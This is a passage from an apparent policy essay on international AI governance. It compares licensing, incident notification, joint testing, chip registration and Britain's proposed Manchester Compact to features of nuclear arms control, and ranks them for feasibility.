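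Licensing is only a partial substitute for ownership, because an owner decides what to build, while a licensing agency can only judge what companies bring to it. The agency may also become too sympathetic to the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, partly because critics thought the Commission was too lenient. Officials with early access to a model that is very good at hacking may also start thinking about how to use it. And the agency could not control open-weight models that are already public.

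The politics are also difficult, because the White House has expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. And Chinese officials would learn little from a strict American system unless they could see some of its findings.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to conclude while it leads the G20 in 2027. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI does good and is kept from bad actors.

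The plan combines incident reporting with the outside access that a licence would provide, but it does not mention licences or a register of chips. Britain is also offering other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which has tested both American and Chinese models and could act as a third party for joint tests. Chinese officials might still doubt the neutrality of a close American ally, so a second institute from a country that Beijing trusted would help.

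The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a more useful forum than a group of American allies. But the US government has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Stan reports that after the September summit, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Britain also has little law of its own to offer as a model. The survey of middle powers found 44 British provisions on general-purpose AI but only two on reporting serious incidents, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, which should show how much Britain wants developers to do.

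### How the four compare

The ranking below is a judgement about the next few years, with 1 as the highest.

| Substitute | Nuclear feature it replaces | Feasibility | Common fear it could create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Lessons of a shared crisis | 1 | 2 |
| Joint testing | A demonstrated disaster | 2 | 1 |
| Licensing and early access | State ownership | 3 | 3 |
| Chip registration and monitoring | Counting launchers | 4 | 4 |

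Notification is the most feasible because the two governments have already agreed to it in principle and it limits nothing. It could create much shared fear, but only if something frightening happened and the government concerned reported it honestly. Joint testing could create more, because experts could deliberately look for dangers and both governments would see the evidence. It ranks second for feasibility, but only for open-weight models. Joint tests of the best private models would be about as difficult as monitoring chips.

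Licensing would mainly teach each government about its own companies. A chip register would frighten few people, if any, but it would address the fear of being the only side to hold back, which ruined the Baruch Plan. If the two governments ever agreed to limit frontier models, they would need the register more than the other three measures.

Second-strike forces left the winner of the nuclear arms race as exposed as the loser, and none of the four would do the same for an AI race. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a proposal to create that shared exposure through the threat of sabotage. Without something like it, a government could pass every inspection, believe every test result and still expect to be safer if it reached superintelligence first.
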